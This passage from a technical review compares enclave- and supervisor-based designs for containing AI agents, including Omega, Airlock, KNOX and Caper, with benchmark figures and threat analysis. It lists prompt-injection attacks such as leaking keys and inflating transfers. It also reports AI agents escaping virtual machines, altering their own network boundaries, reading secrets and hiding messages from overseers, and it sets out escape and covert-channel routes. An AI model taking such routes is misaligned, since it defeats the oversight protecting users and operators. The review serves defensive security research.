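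- In the middle are the agent platform, which controls the network, storage and GPU, and the orchestrator, which starts agents and enforces the policy. Together they act as the supervisor.
- At the bottom are the agents and the program that runs the language model. Each agent has its own memory and no direct access to the network or a disk.

The processor has too few levels to give every agent its own, so it separates the agents from the supervisor but not from one another. The platform isolates the agents from each other in software, by controlling which memory each one can address.

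### One tool call

Suppose an agent needs share prices from a market data service.

1. The agent writes its request in MCP, a common format for connecting agents to tools, and hands it to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator extracts the service, the function and the arguments, and compares them with the policy. A policy can restrict all three, limit the number of calls, or require the user's approval. The orchestrator refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
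3. If the request breaks a rule, the agent receives an error message and can try something else. Otherwise the platform sends the request and returns the reply.
4. The orchestrator logs the request and its decision. The platform encrypts the log entry and numbers it from a counter that only goes up, so the cloud company can't alter the log or restore an older copy without detection.
5. At the end of the task, the user receives the result, the relevant part of the log, and attestation covering the model, the agent's code, the policy, the input and the output.

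The policy check takes about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model to produce a request. Omega writes log entries in batches to save time. If the host stops the machine before a batch reaches the disk, the last entries are presumably lost, although the calls they record may already have taken effect.

Omega also checks messages between agents but, unlike Ryoan, doesn't track what data an agent has read. Whoever writes the policy has to foresee and forbid any messages that could carry secrets to an agent with network access.

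### The cost of one enclave per agent

Bodea and colleagues reject giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine because such machines start slowly and take up too much room, though this design would be simpler and separate the agents better.

In the Omega paper's tests, a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start and an ordinary one about 6.5. A new agent in Omega started in about a tenth of a second because the virtual machine was already running. Attestation adds 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega stores these measurements and reuses them, so for a later request it only has to measure the input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

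SEV-SNP also limits a server to roughly 500 confidential virtual machines. Each runs its own operating system. In a test with idle agents, separate virtual machines used more than ten times as much memory as Omega.

Bodea and colleagues simulated scheduling for 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using twelve hours of request records from Microsoft's cloud. With one confidential virtual machine per agent, the median request waited 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with containers. One request in a hundred waited more than 38 seconds, over 22 times as long as with containers. Omega's delays were close to those of containers.

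The 18-second start-up time depends heavily on the software that the machine loads. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025), which shares most of its authors with Omega, reports 8.3 seconds. *Reducio* (2026) lists times from 6.8 seconds down to about a third of a second for stripped-down designs. The relative slowdown seems more reliable. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) cites earlier work in which SEV-SNP lengthened start-up by as much as 231%, and Omega's figures imply about 180%.

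Faster starts should also shorten the scheduling delays. The limit of 500 machines would remain, but it matters mainly to a cloud company with thousands of short-lived agents. Bodea and colleagues accept that a long-running agent can spread its startup overhead over its working life. A clinic with five permanent agents could easily run each one in its own enclave.

Omega is reasonably fast in ordinary work. Bodea and colleagues tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks, such as tracking an order, on imitation websites. Each step was 5% to 20% faster than with separate confidential virtual machines, but on average 7% slower than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than with containers. They write in their introduction that Omega matches the performance of unprotected systems, which somewhat overstates these results. They also write there that messages between agents are more than ten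 times as fast as with separate enclaves, but the gain they measured was 3 to 7.5 times.

### Attacks in the evaluation

To test the policy engine, Bodea and colleagues adapted *MCPSecBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on MCP that includes five sample tool servers and deliberately vulnerable client programs. They wrote their own attacks and used mock tools that reported any misuse. For each type of attack, they gave the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B 20 ordinary requests along with a malicious instruction, and repeated the set ten times.

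| What the malicious instruction asked for | Success without the policy | Success with it | Rule that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email secret keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% | Only approved recipients or files |
| Buy a second guitar | 90% | 0% | One purchase per task |
| Read a forbidden file | 100% | 0% | Only approved files |
| Display the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% | Tool not on the allowlist |
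| Add $1,000 to a bank transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses | User's approval |

The zeros show that the engine enforces its rules. They are weak evidence that it would stop unanticipated attacks, because the researchers wrote each policy knowing what the attack would do. For example, a limit of one purchase will always block the purchase of a second guitar, but a real user has to think of that limit beforehand.

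The user also has to write the policy correctly. The paper's sample policy for the guitar names the tool "buy_item" but counts calls to "but_item". An engine that counted zero calls for an unknown name would let the agent buy any number of guitars. The tested version presumably had the right name.

In the bank transfer, the policy leaves the decision to the user, who must notice that the amount is $1,125 instead of $125. Omega's policy language can also restrict the amount, which would be safer when the user knows the amount in advance.

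Bodea and colleagues' evaluation left out attacks they consider impossible by design, such as a false tool server posing as a real one. Omega attests tools before using them, which establishes that the agent has reached the tool someone measured, but not that the tool was harmless. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) write in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that Omega's benchmark results show that, without attestation, attackers can easily impersonate tool servers, but the evaluation didn't include that attack.

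The policy stopped the harmful calls but did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests under normal conditions and 71% when it had read malicious instructions. With the policy on, it made the correct call for 81%, because error messages sometimes led it back to the user's task. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek fell from 76% to 18% and recovered only to 27% with the policy on.

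### A boundary that the prototype lacks

The prototype doesn't include the three privilege levels, so none of the tests measured how much they slow an agent. Bodea and colleagues estimated this from the time the processor takes to switch between levels. A round trip takes about a hundredth of a millisecond, so the levels should slow an agent by no more than 0.03%.

That estimate is plausible. The policy results don't depend on the levels, because the agents in those tests misused tools and didn't try to break out. But the levels are meant to protect the policy engine from a hostile agent, and the evaluation provides no evidence of how well they would.

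Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to verify Omega's attestation protocol. The proof shows that if a user's checks succeed, a genuine Omega machine produced the answer, and no eavesdropper on the network learned the request or the answer. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works, and it doesn't cover the separation between agents or the policy engine's code.

Forough and colleagues call Omega one of the more comprehensive systems of its kind. But they point out that if an agent passes a task to an agent elsewhere, which passes it on again, Omega can't fully establish whose software produced the answer or whether the evidence is recent.

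### If an agent takes over a level

Omega's main adversary is the cloud company, which may control the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the storage. Bodea and colleagues distrust agents, models and tools until Omega has measured them, then assume that each behaves as measured. This assumption is strange for an agent, because a malicious web page can change what the agent does without changing its code or its measurement. Omega's policy does restrict such an agent, as the benchmark shows, but the threat model excludes an attacker who takes over a component's software after Omega has admitted it.

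An agent that controls just its own process can misuse only the tools its policy allows. If it breaks the software separation and controls the whole bottom level, it can read the other agents' data, copy the model and alter its answers to everyone. It can also make requests in other agents' names, which lets it use all of their permissions. The policy engine would still block any action that no agent is allowed to take. The log would survive too, but it would attribute those requests to the wrong agents.

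Sharing a machine therefore makes one escape much more damaging, as sharing a message board did for OpenAI. An agent that breaks out of its compartment in a shared machine exposes every other agent, whereas with separate enclaves it would expose only its own enclave.

If an agent took control of the middle level, nothing would enforce the policy. The agent could use the network connection and the keys to stored data, and could write false log entries. The monitor at the top would still be intact, but it doesn't check agents' requests. It would correctly report which software the machine had started with, so attestation would still reassure a new customer. Users would keep the log extracts they had already received. The agent would still be in a virtual machine, and any network filter on the host would still apply, but this last barrier would be operated by the cloud company, which Omega treats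 as an adversary.

The middle level contains a lot of software that could be attacked. In the prototype, the platform is based on Linux and the orchestrator is a Python program, and they also rely on a policy engine, storage software and GPU software. Agents can reach all this only through nine functions, which reduces the risk, but the orchestrator still has to interpret whatever they send. Dinaburg's agent escaped its virtual machine partly through flaws in the Linux kernel.

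Abdollahi and colleagues object that a supervisor inside the agent's own confidential virtual machine is exposed if the agent takes over that machine, so Airlock gives the supervisor a separate enclave. They also suggest that the supervisor's part could be built on AMD processors using privilege levels. How well these levels protect the supervisor depends largely on how little code the middle level contains and whether the processor keeps the levels separate. A flaw in SEV-SNP itself could break the separation between all the levels at once.

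Omega's exclusions matter more because of who its adversary is and because its agents share a machine. It excludes physical attacks, although the cloud company owns the server, so customers must trust its staff not to tamper with the hardware. It also excludes side channels, although agents that distrust one another share the processor and the program running the model batches their requests together. An agent might learn about another's work from delays, or use delays to send it a message, as in Lampson's covert channels. Omega excludes denial of service too, although a single fault in the middle level could stop every customer's agent.

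### KNOX and AgenTEE

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) also puts the agent and its supervisor in one confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX. It is designed for companies that must show regulators how an agent behaves without revealing the model. Before the agent reads any outside material, a second model, the planner, turns the user's request into an ordered list of tool calls. A monitor then allows a call only if its tool, arguments and position match the list exactly.

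KNOX also checks disclosures of personal data. For each one, the monitor identifies the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms of the transfer, and a language model judges whether privacy law permits it. In tests with mock tools, exact matching blocked every unplanned call and allowed every planned one. The language model judge was less reliable, missing 18% of the unlawful disclosures with one of the three agent models.

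An exact list suits tasks whose details are all known beforehand. If an agent has to summarise product reviews and email the summary, the planner probably couldn't specify the email's text before anyone has read the reviews. Duddu and colleagues accept that the monitor may block harmless actions, because the share of blocked actions is useful to a regulator.

The monitor also can't observe what a tool's program does once it is running. In 100 cases of forbidden system calls, the monitor alone stopped 74, and the monitor combined with Linux's process restrictions stopped all 100. The attestation doesn't directly prove that those restrictions were in place. Duddu and colleagues leave that proof for future work.

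KNOX is designed for an untrusted host, but otherwise its attacker controls only the outside material that the agent reads. The planner and the agent are standard models from trusted sources, so KNOX's guarantees do not cover a model that is hostile from the start. An agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel could presumably interfere with the monitor.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's software, the model and other companies' applications in separate Arm CCA enclaves, which communicate through memory that the device's operating system can't read. Omega rejects using separate enclaves, but AgenTEE runs on a user's own device, where only a few are needed. Its adversaries are the operating system and the companies, which might try to copy one another's models or code. It assumes that the user trusts the device.

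In AgenTEE's tests, answers took at most 5.15% longer than with ordinary processes. No CCA hardware was on sale, so the tests ran on a prototype board, and they measured only the exchange between the agent and the model. The board was so slow that answers took between one and a half and eight minutes, which would make any small fixed delay look negligible. The figure also excludes the time to start the enclaves, so it doesn't address Omega's main objection.

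If an agent took over its own AgenTEE enclave, it would still face a hardware barrier around the model and the other applications. An agent in Omega would not face that barrier. But AgenTEE has no supervisor that checks the agent's requests against a policy. The Airlock paper, which has the same lead author as AgenTEE's, notes that AgenTEE "does not consider malicious agents".

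## Airlock: the agent and its supervisor in separate enclaves

Abdollahi and colleagues published Airlock in November 2026 to deal with the malicious agents that AgenTEE leaves out. Recent escapes prompted the work. One report they cite, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* from October, describes a test in which OpenAI's strongest models attacked the company's own containment. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across isolated tasks.

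Airlock runs the agent and its tools in one confidential virtual machine and the supervisor in another on the same computer. The processor keeps each machine out of the other's memory and keeps the host out of both. The agent's enclave reaches the outside through two devices, one for files and one for connections to other programs, and software in the supervisor's enclave operates both devices. An agent that takes over its kernel controls a machine that holds only the agent's own work, unlike in Omega.

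### Locking the enclave's channels

The software in a confidential virtual machine can normally share memory with the host at any time, and the host can send that data anywhere. In *Sharing is caring*, Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that TEEs therefore provide only half of what confidentiality needs. Without limits on the channels through which data leave, the customer has to trust all the code inside, which makes little sense when an agent writes and runs new code as it works. The paper presents MICA, the team's own system, as a modern approach to Lampson's confinement problem.

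MICA enforces its limits in the Realm Management Monitor, the Arm CCA firmware that controls which memory each confidential virtual machine can reach. A virtual machine gives this firmware a policy that lists the other virtual machines it may exchange data with, the memory it shares with them, and the events that may hand control to the host. The firmware blocks any event not listed in the policy. It can also let an event through after removing information that might carry a message.

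A virtual machine starts without these limits because it needs the host's help to boot. When it uploads its policy, the firmware removes all memory shared with the host that the policy doesn't cover. The firmware then checks that the policies of the connected virtual machines agree, and only then opens the channels between them. After that, nobody can change the policy, including the virtual machine. If the policies conflict, the firmware fails safe by shutting down the virtual machine that uploaded the faulty policy.

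A policy can also limit how neighbouring virtual machines communicate, since closing off one would achieve little if its neighbour forwarded everything it received. The firmware can then attest the whole group, with its policies and open channels, in a single report. One of MICA's test scenarios has the same structure as Airlock, with an agent in one virtual machine that can reach the network only through a trusted gateway in another. Setting up such a group took little time in tests on a development board. Booting took 2–4% longer, uploading a policy took about 1.5 seconds, and attesting two virtual machines together took about a quarter of a second.

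The firmware is also fairly small. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) reports about 33,000 lines of code in it, and another half a million in the more privileged monitor that works with it. The operating system inside a confidential virtual machine has at least 26 million. MICA adds 3,723 lines, which is a 7% increase by Al Sadi and colleagues' count, evidently from a base larger than 33,000 lines.

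### Starting an agent

Airlock takes its supervisor from OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents under enforced rules. OpenShell is part of a larger design, which *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) presents as a safety layer spanning software and hardware. According to NVIDIA's product page, OpenShell denies access by default and enforces its policy outside the agent's process. It would typically run the agent and the supervisor in two containers, which share a kernel if they are on the same machine. Airlock runs them in separate enclaves instead. Existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run in Airlock unmodified.

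An agent starts as follows:

1. Both virtual machines boot and upload their MICA policies. Each policy identifies the other machine by a hash of its starting software, and both mark the agent's enclave as unable to share memory with the host.
2. The firmware checks that the policies match. It then opens an area of memory that only the two enclaves can use, and removes everything the agent's enclave still shares with the host.
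3. The agent's enclave loads its file system from the supervisor's enclave through this memory.
4. The user creates an agent by supplying a list of network destinations, a list of file paths and the credentials the agent will need.
5. A launcher in the agent's enclave creates a container. The supervisor connects to the *broker*, a small program inside the container, and the broker starts the agent.

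The order of these steps should prevent the agent from ever running in an unlocked enclave. The agent's enclave gets its files through the shared memory, which opens only after the firmware has locked the channels.

Airlock thus has two kinds of policy. MICA's policy sets which virtual machines can communicate, and it cannot change while they run. The user's policy sets which websites and files the agent may use. According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell can load new network rules while the agent is running, but its restrictions on processes are fixed from the start. Adjustable network rules are convenient because few users know in advance every site a task will need, but they also allow an agent to get more access by persuading the user to grant it.

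### A web request

Suppose the agent tries to fetch a page from a travel site. The broker intercepts the request and passes it through the connection device to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request (such as reading a page or submitting a form) against the network policy. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection through its own network card and relays the data in both directions. The host assigns that card directly to the supervisor's enclave and does not handle the traffic.

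Containment does not depend on the broker, which runs on the agent's side. An agent that takes over the broker, or the kernel beneath it, can invent any request, but the supervisor treats every request as untrusted input and checks it. The supervisor's enclave also refuses all connections from the agent's enclave and only opens connections to it, so the agent cannot directly contact other programs in the supervisor's enclave.

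The agent receives only placeholders for passwords and keys. The supervisor replaces a placeholder with the real credential only in requests to destinations the user has approved for that credential. If the agent found another way onto the network, it would have none of the user's credentials to log in with.

The agent can still use a credential without seeing it. For example, it can delete a database if the key allows deletion and the policy permits the request. Some websites also repeat parts of a request in their replies, which could reveal the real key to the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest credentials that are harder to reuse when stolen.

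### A file write

The agent's entire file system is a folder on the supervisor's disk. When the agent saves a file, the kernel in its enclave usually holds the change in memory for a while and then sends it to a file server in the supervisor's enclave. The server does not follow links that lead out of the folder, and it carries out a request only if a policy engine allows it.

The engine applies its rules in layers. Airlock comes with basic rules that load before the agent's enclave boots, and the user's file policy adds layers that can only narrow what those rules allow. A request must satisfy every layer that applies to the account it came from.

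The engine decides a file's access rights when a program opens it and reuses that decision until the file is closed. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of shortcut. If a user tightened the policy mid-task, the agent could presumably keep writing to files it had already opened.

A more serious problem is that the engine relies on the kernel in the agent's enclave to identify which account sent a request. An agent that controls the kernel can presumably name the administrator's account and avoid the layers written for its own. The basic rules for the administrator would still apply, and the agent could not leave the folder. But against a hostile kernel, the user's file policy seems to protect less than the paper's summary suggests. The network policy doesn't have this weakness, because the supervisor checks each destination itself.

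### A record before the connection opens

The supervisor's enclave also keeps a log, the *agent ledger*. It records the policies in force, decisions about files, the connections the agent requests and those that leave the enclave. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the chain. The ledger regularly sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service outside the device that accepts new entries but never alters or removes old ones. When the agent is idle, the ledger still writes a record every ten seconds, so an auditor can tell an inactive agent from a log that has stopped.

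The chain begins with the attestation of the supervisor's enclave, so an outsider can check which software wrote the log and which policies applied to the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that accepts a request only after verifying that the agent is confined under a known policy.

Under the fail-safe rule, a new encrypted web connection waits until Azure has stored its record. This adds an average of 259 milliseconds per connection, most of which is Azure's response time. Tasks in the tests opened an average of 14.6 such connections, so the rule added about 3.8 seconds per task.

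Waiting for a response before each file operation would have been too slow. The most file-intensive run made 236,000 file requests, and waiting for each in turn at Azure's median response time of 213 milliseconds would have added about 14 hours. Sending the records afterwards added 0.16 seconds.

The rule applies only when a connection opens, so it doesn't cover later requests that an agent sends over the same connection. The log stores the destination but not the content, so a theft of data through an approved site would look like any other visit. While Azure was unreachable, an agent could still make unencrypted web requests and address lookups, as far as the network policy allowed.

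### Speed on a development board

Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which accessed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. They chose 12 tasks from a public benchmark: four that mainly used the disk, four that mainly used memory and four that mainly used the network. They ran each task six times in each configuration. The table gives mean seconds per task.

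| | OpenShell in one enclave | Airlock without the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Web searches and other remote tools | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Work on the device | 15.5 | 20.7 |
| Total | 85.7 | 91.4 |

Airlock made tasks 7% slower. With the ledger on, the mean task time rose to 95.0 seconds, 11% above the baseline. Users would hardly notice the delay, mainly because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. But work on the device itself took a third longer, and it would make up more of the total time with a faster model.

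The small differences are noisy. For example, disk-heavy tasks ran 4% faster with Airlock because the agent happened to finish them in fewer steps. The baseline agent already runs in a confidential virtual machine, so the comparison leaves out any overhead relative to an ordinary one. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

Separate tests of the devices show where the slowdown comes from. Connections between the two enclaves carried 51–70% less data per second than connections within one enclave, but even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, exceeded the 2.5 that the board's network card can handle. Very short messages were slightly faster than before. Most file operations were no more than 14% slower.

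The exception was forced disk writes, which programs such as databases use to ensure data survive a power cut. The agent's enclave normally collects changes and sends them later, but a forced write must go through the supervisor's enclave to the disk before the program can continue. These writes took 2.5 times as long, and throughput fell by 35%.

All these timings are approximate because Abdollahi and colleagues ran the tests on a cheap development board that emulates the protected part of the machine in software. They expect real hardware to be faster, because the processor could deliver signals from the disk and network card straight to the supervisor's enclave. Airlock adds no hardware of its own, but it needs a processor with Arm CCA, and none was commercially available at the time of the tests. The paper names NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as processors that could run it.

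Tests on the board can't show how well the protection works, because the board lacks the hardware that enforces it. The evaluation also includes no attempt by an agent to break out. The case for Airlock's security is therefore still an argument from its design, without the kind of evidence that Dinaburg's test produced about how a boundary fails under attack.

### What survives a takeover

| What the attacker controls | What should still hold | What the user loses |
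|---|---|---|
| The agent's enclave, including its kernel | The network policy, the basic file rules, the real credentials and the log | Whatever the agent can damage or misuse within those limits |
| The agent's enclave and the host | The same, if the supervisor's disk has its own protection | The secrecy of anything the agent can read, and any assurance that the system keeps running |
| The supervisor's enclave | Records already in the outside ledger | The policy, the credentials and the reliability of later records |

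Airlock works best against an agent that controls only its own enclave. The agent fully controls a computer there, but its requests must still go through the supervisor.

If the host helps the agent, Airlock's guarantee is much weaker. It still protects the checkpoint but no longer fully confines the agent. The firmware stops the host and the agent from sharing memory, but the agent's enclave still uses a few device settings that software on the host emulates. The agent could encode data in those settings or in the timing of its accesses to them, and a hostile host could pass the data to anyone over its own network connection. The host could also act on the agent's behalf, though without the credentials in the supervisor's enclave.

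An agent would first have to take control of the host, either through those few emulated settings or with outside help. Dinaburg's agent could attack a set of emulated devices and a large networking library. Airlock gives an agent much less to attack, which may matter as much in practice as the enclave around the supervisor.

Storage is another weak point if the host is hostile. Arm CCA protects memory but not the disk. The disk holds the basic file rules as well as the agent's files, so a host that could alter it might be able to change the rules before they load. Abdollahi and colleagues tried adding ShieldFS, a system that encrypts the disk and detects when someone has restored an older copy. Reading large blocks slowed from 112 to 14 megabytes per second. They attribute the slowdown to the board's lack of encryption hardware and expect a far smaller one on current processors.

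Everything else depends on the supervisor's enclave, which contains a lot of code: a full Linux kernel, OpenShell, the file server and the ledger. The agent can reach only some of this code, but by default the supervisor's kernel directly processes data from the agent's connection device, because that is faster. A flaw in the code that does this would be in the enclave's most privileged software, and attestation wouldn't reveal a takeover.

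If an attacker takes over the supervisor's enclave, they get the credentials and can write false records from then on, but they cannot change the entries already in Azure. Each entry has a size limit, so for very busy periods it holds only some of the records and a count of the rest. The attacker could delete the remaining records from the device. Every encrypted web connection opened before the takeover would still be in the log, because none could open until it was recorded.

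Abdollahi and colleagues also assume that the firmware and processor, which both enclaves share, have no flaw that could open both at once.

### What the guarantees leave out

Airlock's guarantees do not cover denial of service, misuse of permitted services, the remaining covert channels, physical attacks or the correctness of the agent's work. Of these, denial of service is the least worrying for containment, because stopping the supervisor also cuts off the agent.

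Misuse of permitted services is the most important risk, because nearly every agent needs at least one. In the tests, the agent sent its conversations to OpenAI, so OpenAI had to be on the allowlist. Running the model locally would remove that connection, and Al Sadi and colleagues tested MICA with a small model in a third virtual machine. Larger models need a graphics processor. Forough and colleagues point out that Arm CCA does not by itself protect the memory of a separate graphics processor, which would need its own TEE.

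### Other places for the supervisor

Airlock currently works only with Arm CCA. Abdollahi and colleagues think Intel could support the same design by changing the firmware behind TDX, but they expect that supporting it on AMD's SEV-SNP would be harder.

They also discuss moving the supervisor onto a separate chip. NVIDIA promotes this approach with Sentry, which runs on its BlueField processors, chips that handle a server's network traffic. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes it as governing agents' access requests, monitoring their activity and containing threats from an isolated hardware layer. A supervisor there would not share a processor with the agent, which should remove some covert channels and some shared causes of failure. The designers would still have to ensure that the agent's machine could not bypass the chip.

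### Would it have prevented the earlier incidents?

Nobody has rerun the earlier incidents under Airlock, so the answers here are inferences from its design.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's network controls refused a direct connection, but agents got out through Artifactory, the package service they were allowed to use. Airlock would also have refused the direct connection. However, if Artifactory had been on the allowlist, Airlock's supervisor would have passed requests to the flawed service, which had its own internet connection.

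Airlock can restrict the type of request as well as the destination, and a read-only rule would probably have stopped agents from uploading notes for one another. It might not have stopped them from making Artifactory contact other sites, because fetching a package is also a kind of reading. The agents might still have communicated, since OpenAI found that agents could hide messages in web addresses that a shared page then stored. An ordinary proxy can also enforce a read-only rule without an enclave.

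Placeholders would have kept the agents from obtaining Artifactory's shared login, but the agents could still have sent requests that used it. The ledger would have listed their connections to Artifactory, but these would have looked much like normal package downloads. More records would probably not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI's staff already had the essential facts on 27 June and let the test continue.

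The leak from Claude Cowork went to Anthropic's own API, an approved address, using the key to an attacker's account. Airlock would have approved the destination too. Replacing placeholders with real keys doesn't by itself stop an agent from sending a different real key it found in a document. To prevent the leak, the supervisor would have had to reject every key except the user's own.

Anthropic's fix runs this check inside the agent's virtual machine. In Airlock, even an agent that controlled the kernel could not tamper with the same check. The enclave would have made the fix more reliable, but someone would still have had to realise it was needed.

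The other failures divide according to whether the agent attacked the checkpoint or just used what it had:

| Earlier failure | What Airlock would probably have changed | Whether this needs an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took over a host and read 956 secrets | Any secrets in a supervisor's enclave would have stayed hidden | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents changed their own network boundaries | They could not have edited a policy in the supervisor's enclave | Yes, because they had administrator rights |
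| Anthropic's test machines had internet access by mistake | The agent would have had no connection unless a policy listed one | No, refusing by default is enough |
| Cowork's virtual machine could reach a Mac's whole file system | The supervisor would have served only one folder | No, connecting only that folder is enough |
| Dinaburg's agent took over its host | The agent would have had fewer devices to attack, and the supervisor would have survived | Only for the supervisor's survival |
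| Coding agents wrote files that trusted programs then ran | Very little, if those programs run outside the agent's enclave | An enclave would not help |

Airlock does little to stop harmful files because it carries out each permitted write as soon as the request arrives. Its file policy checks the path and the account, not the content. If the agent may write to a folder, the supervisor will store a harmful settings file there just as it would a useful report.

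## Holding back an agent's changes until they are checked

An agent would be useless if nothing could leave its isolated environment. Airlock lets every permitted change take effect at once, but a design can instead keep a way to reverse each change, or hold it until a person or a program has checked it.

### Undo and its limits

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting an agent act first and reversing its mistakes afterwards. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code that will perform it.

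For files and databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. It can have the language model write a reverse operation, which it tests in a separate container, or it can keep the old version until the user accepts the new one. Keeping the old version takes more time and storage but is more dependable, because the reverse operation relies on the same model whose mistake it may have to undo.

For actions that cannot be undone, GoEX limits the damage by giving the agent credentials only for services that the user's request mentions. An agent asked to send a Slack message, for example, gets no access to the user's bank. This restriction would not have helped in the paper's main example, in which an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The user had asked it to send an email, so it would have had the email credentials.

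Later work sorts actions by how well someone can undo them:

- A *reversible* action has an exact inverse. If an agent edits a private file and the system has saved the old version, the system can put it back.
- A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable result. An agent can cancel a refundable order, perhaps for a fee.
- An *irreversible* action, such as sending an email, has no adequate remedy.

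*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this division to 1987 database research on "sagas", long transactions that a system repairs step by step when one part fails.

Even a file edit is not always reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for reversibility: the system has recorded the old state in full, whoever is acting can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but this fails the third condition if an outsider has already read the message.

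Restoring an old version can also destroy someone else's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later edits when they were in a different paragraph from the change being undone. When both were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

### Snapshots before each command

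A *transactional sandbox* saves a snapshot, runs a command, and then keeps the result or restores the snapshot. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes one that copies the project folder before any command that might change it. The sandbox blocked all 20 commands from a list of destructive ones and rolled back all 20 commands that failed partway.

Taking a snapshot of a 250-megabyte folder added 1.82 seconds to a software installation that normally took 4.69 seconds. Yan reports this as a 14.5% overhead, but the times imply 39%. A bigger weakness is that the sandbox restores the snapshot only when a command reports an error. If a command deletes the wrong files but finishes normally, the deletion is not undone, so the snapshot protects against half-finished changes more than harmful ones.

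*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes faster snapshots, one after every tool call. It added 1% to the running time of nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On 16 build and configuration tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%. When snapshots add so little time, deciding which changes to keep is the harder problem.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, base the decision to keep or undo an agent's changes on what a command did when it ran. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container with no network access and records its effects. A second language model compares a short report of those effects with the user's request. Caper then either keeps the changes or restores the snapshot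 and tells the agent why.

Caper reduced harm but did not eliminate it:

| Share of tasks that ended in harm | No approval | Six existing systems | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 682 coding tasks with various risks | 19.7% | 14.8–21.2% | 6.7% |
| 102 tasks using a tool with hidden harmful code | 71.6% | 35.3–94.1% | 7.8% |

Each task in the second group had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper's approving model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command, and the approving model typically took another 3.2 seconds.

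The best existing system in the second group shows the agent its changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo mistakes. In 36 of the 102 runs the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those runs ended in harm. This is good evidence that someone other than the agent should decide whether to keep a change before it becomes permanent.

Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to Caper. A program could detect the sandbox and behave well there, or set up harm that happens later. Caper also relies on its container being secure, and an agent as capable as Dinaburg's might escape it.

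### Holding messages in an outbox

Restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email, so the system has to hold the email until it has been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes a private copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon also tracks which results came from which sources. If an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it and drafts a Slack message from the summary, Cordon can trace the message back to the password even though each step looks routine.

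Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 risky test tasks, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built these tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would stop other attacks. Rolling back changes took a median of about four milliseconds. When the approver allowed every flagged action, tasks took 23% longer on average, including the wait for approval. A busy person would presumably take longer to respond than the approver in the test.

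*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets reversible actions happen immediately and compensates for them if the task fails, but holds irreversible ones until the end. In a test with emails, it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. The approach depends on someone having classified each tool correctly.

An outbox works for email because the agent can usually continue without a reply, but not for a web search, where the agent needs the answer to choose its next step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found even basic rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

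### A decision at every exit

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes open-source software that runs each job in a small virtual machine with no network card. The agent can affect the outside only through a few channels that the host operates. A separate program, the *signer*, allows or refuses each request to start a command from the host, open a connection or change a file in the user's project. It also signs a record of each decision.

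The threat model treats everything inside the virtual machine as hostile, including its kernel, and trusts the host, the signer and the person who approves connections. Under those assumptions, Ghosh guarantees that:

- The signer decides on every command started from the host, and on every outbound connection, before it happens.
- Protected passwords and keys never enter the virtual machine, and the host sends them only to the servers the user has chosen.
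- No file reaches the user's project unless the signer has allowed that file.
- Anyone with the exported record can detect later changes to it.

The first guarantee does not cover every command the agent runs. If the user starts a coding agent with one command and the agent then runs a hundred more inside the virtual machine, the signer decides only on the user's command. The others appear in the record only if the agent uses them to try to affect something outside the virtual machine.

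The agent's file changes come back as a single package after the virtual machine stops. Some files could make an editor or an automated build outside the virtual machine run commands, so the software requires the user's explicit consent for them. This protection depends on having a complete list of such files. The signer checks every file before the software writes any of them, but if writing fails halfway, the software doesn't undo the changes it has already written.

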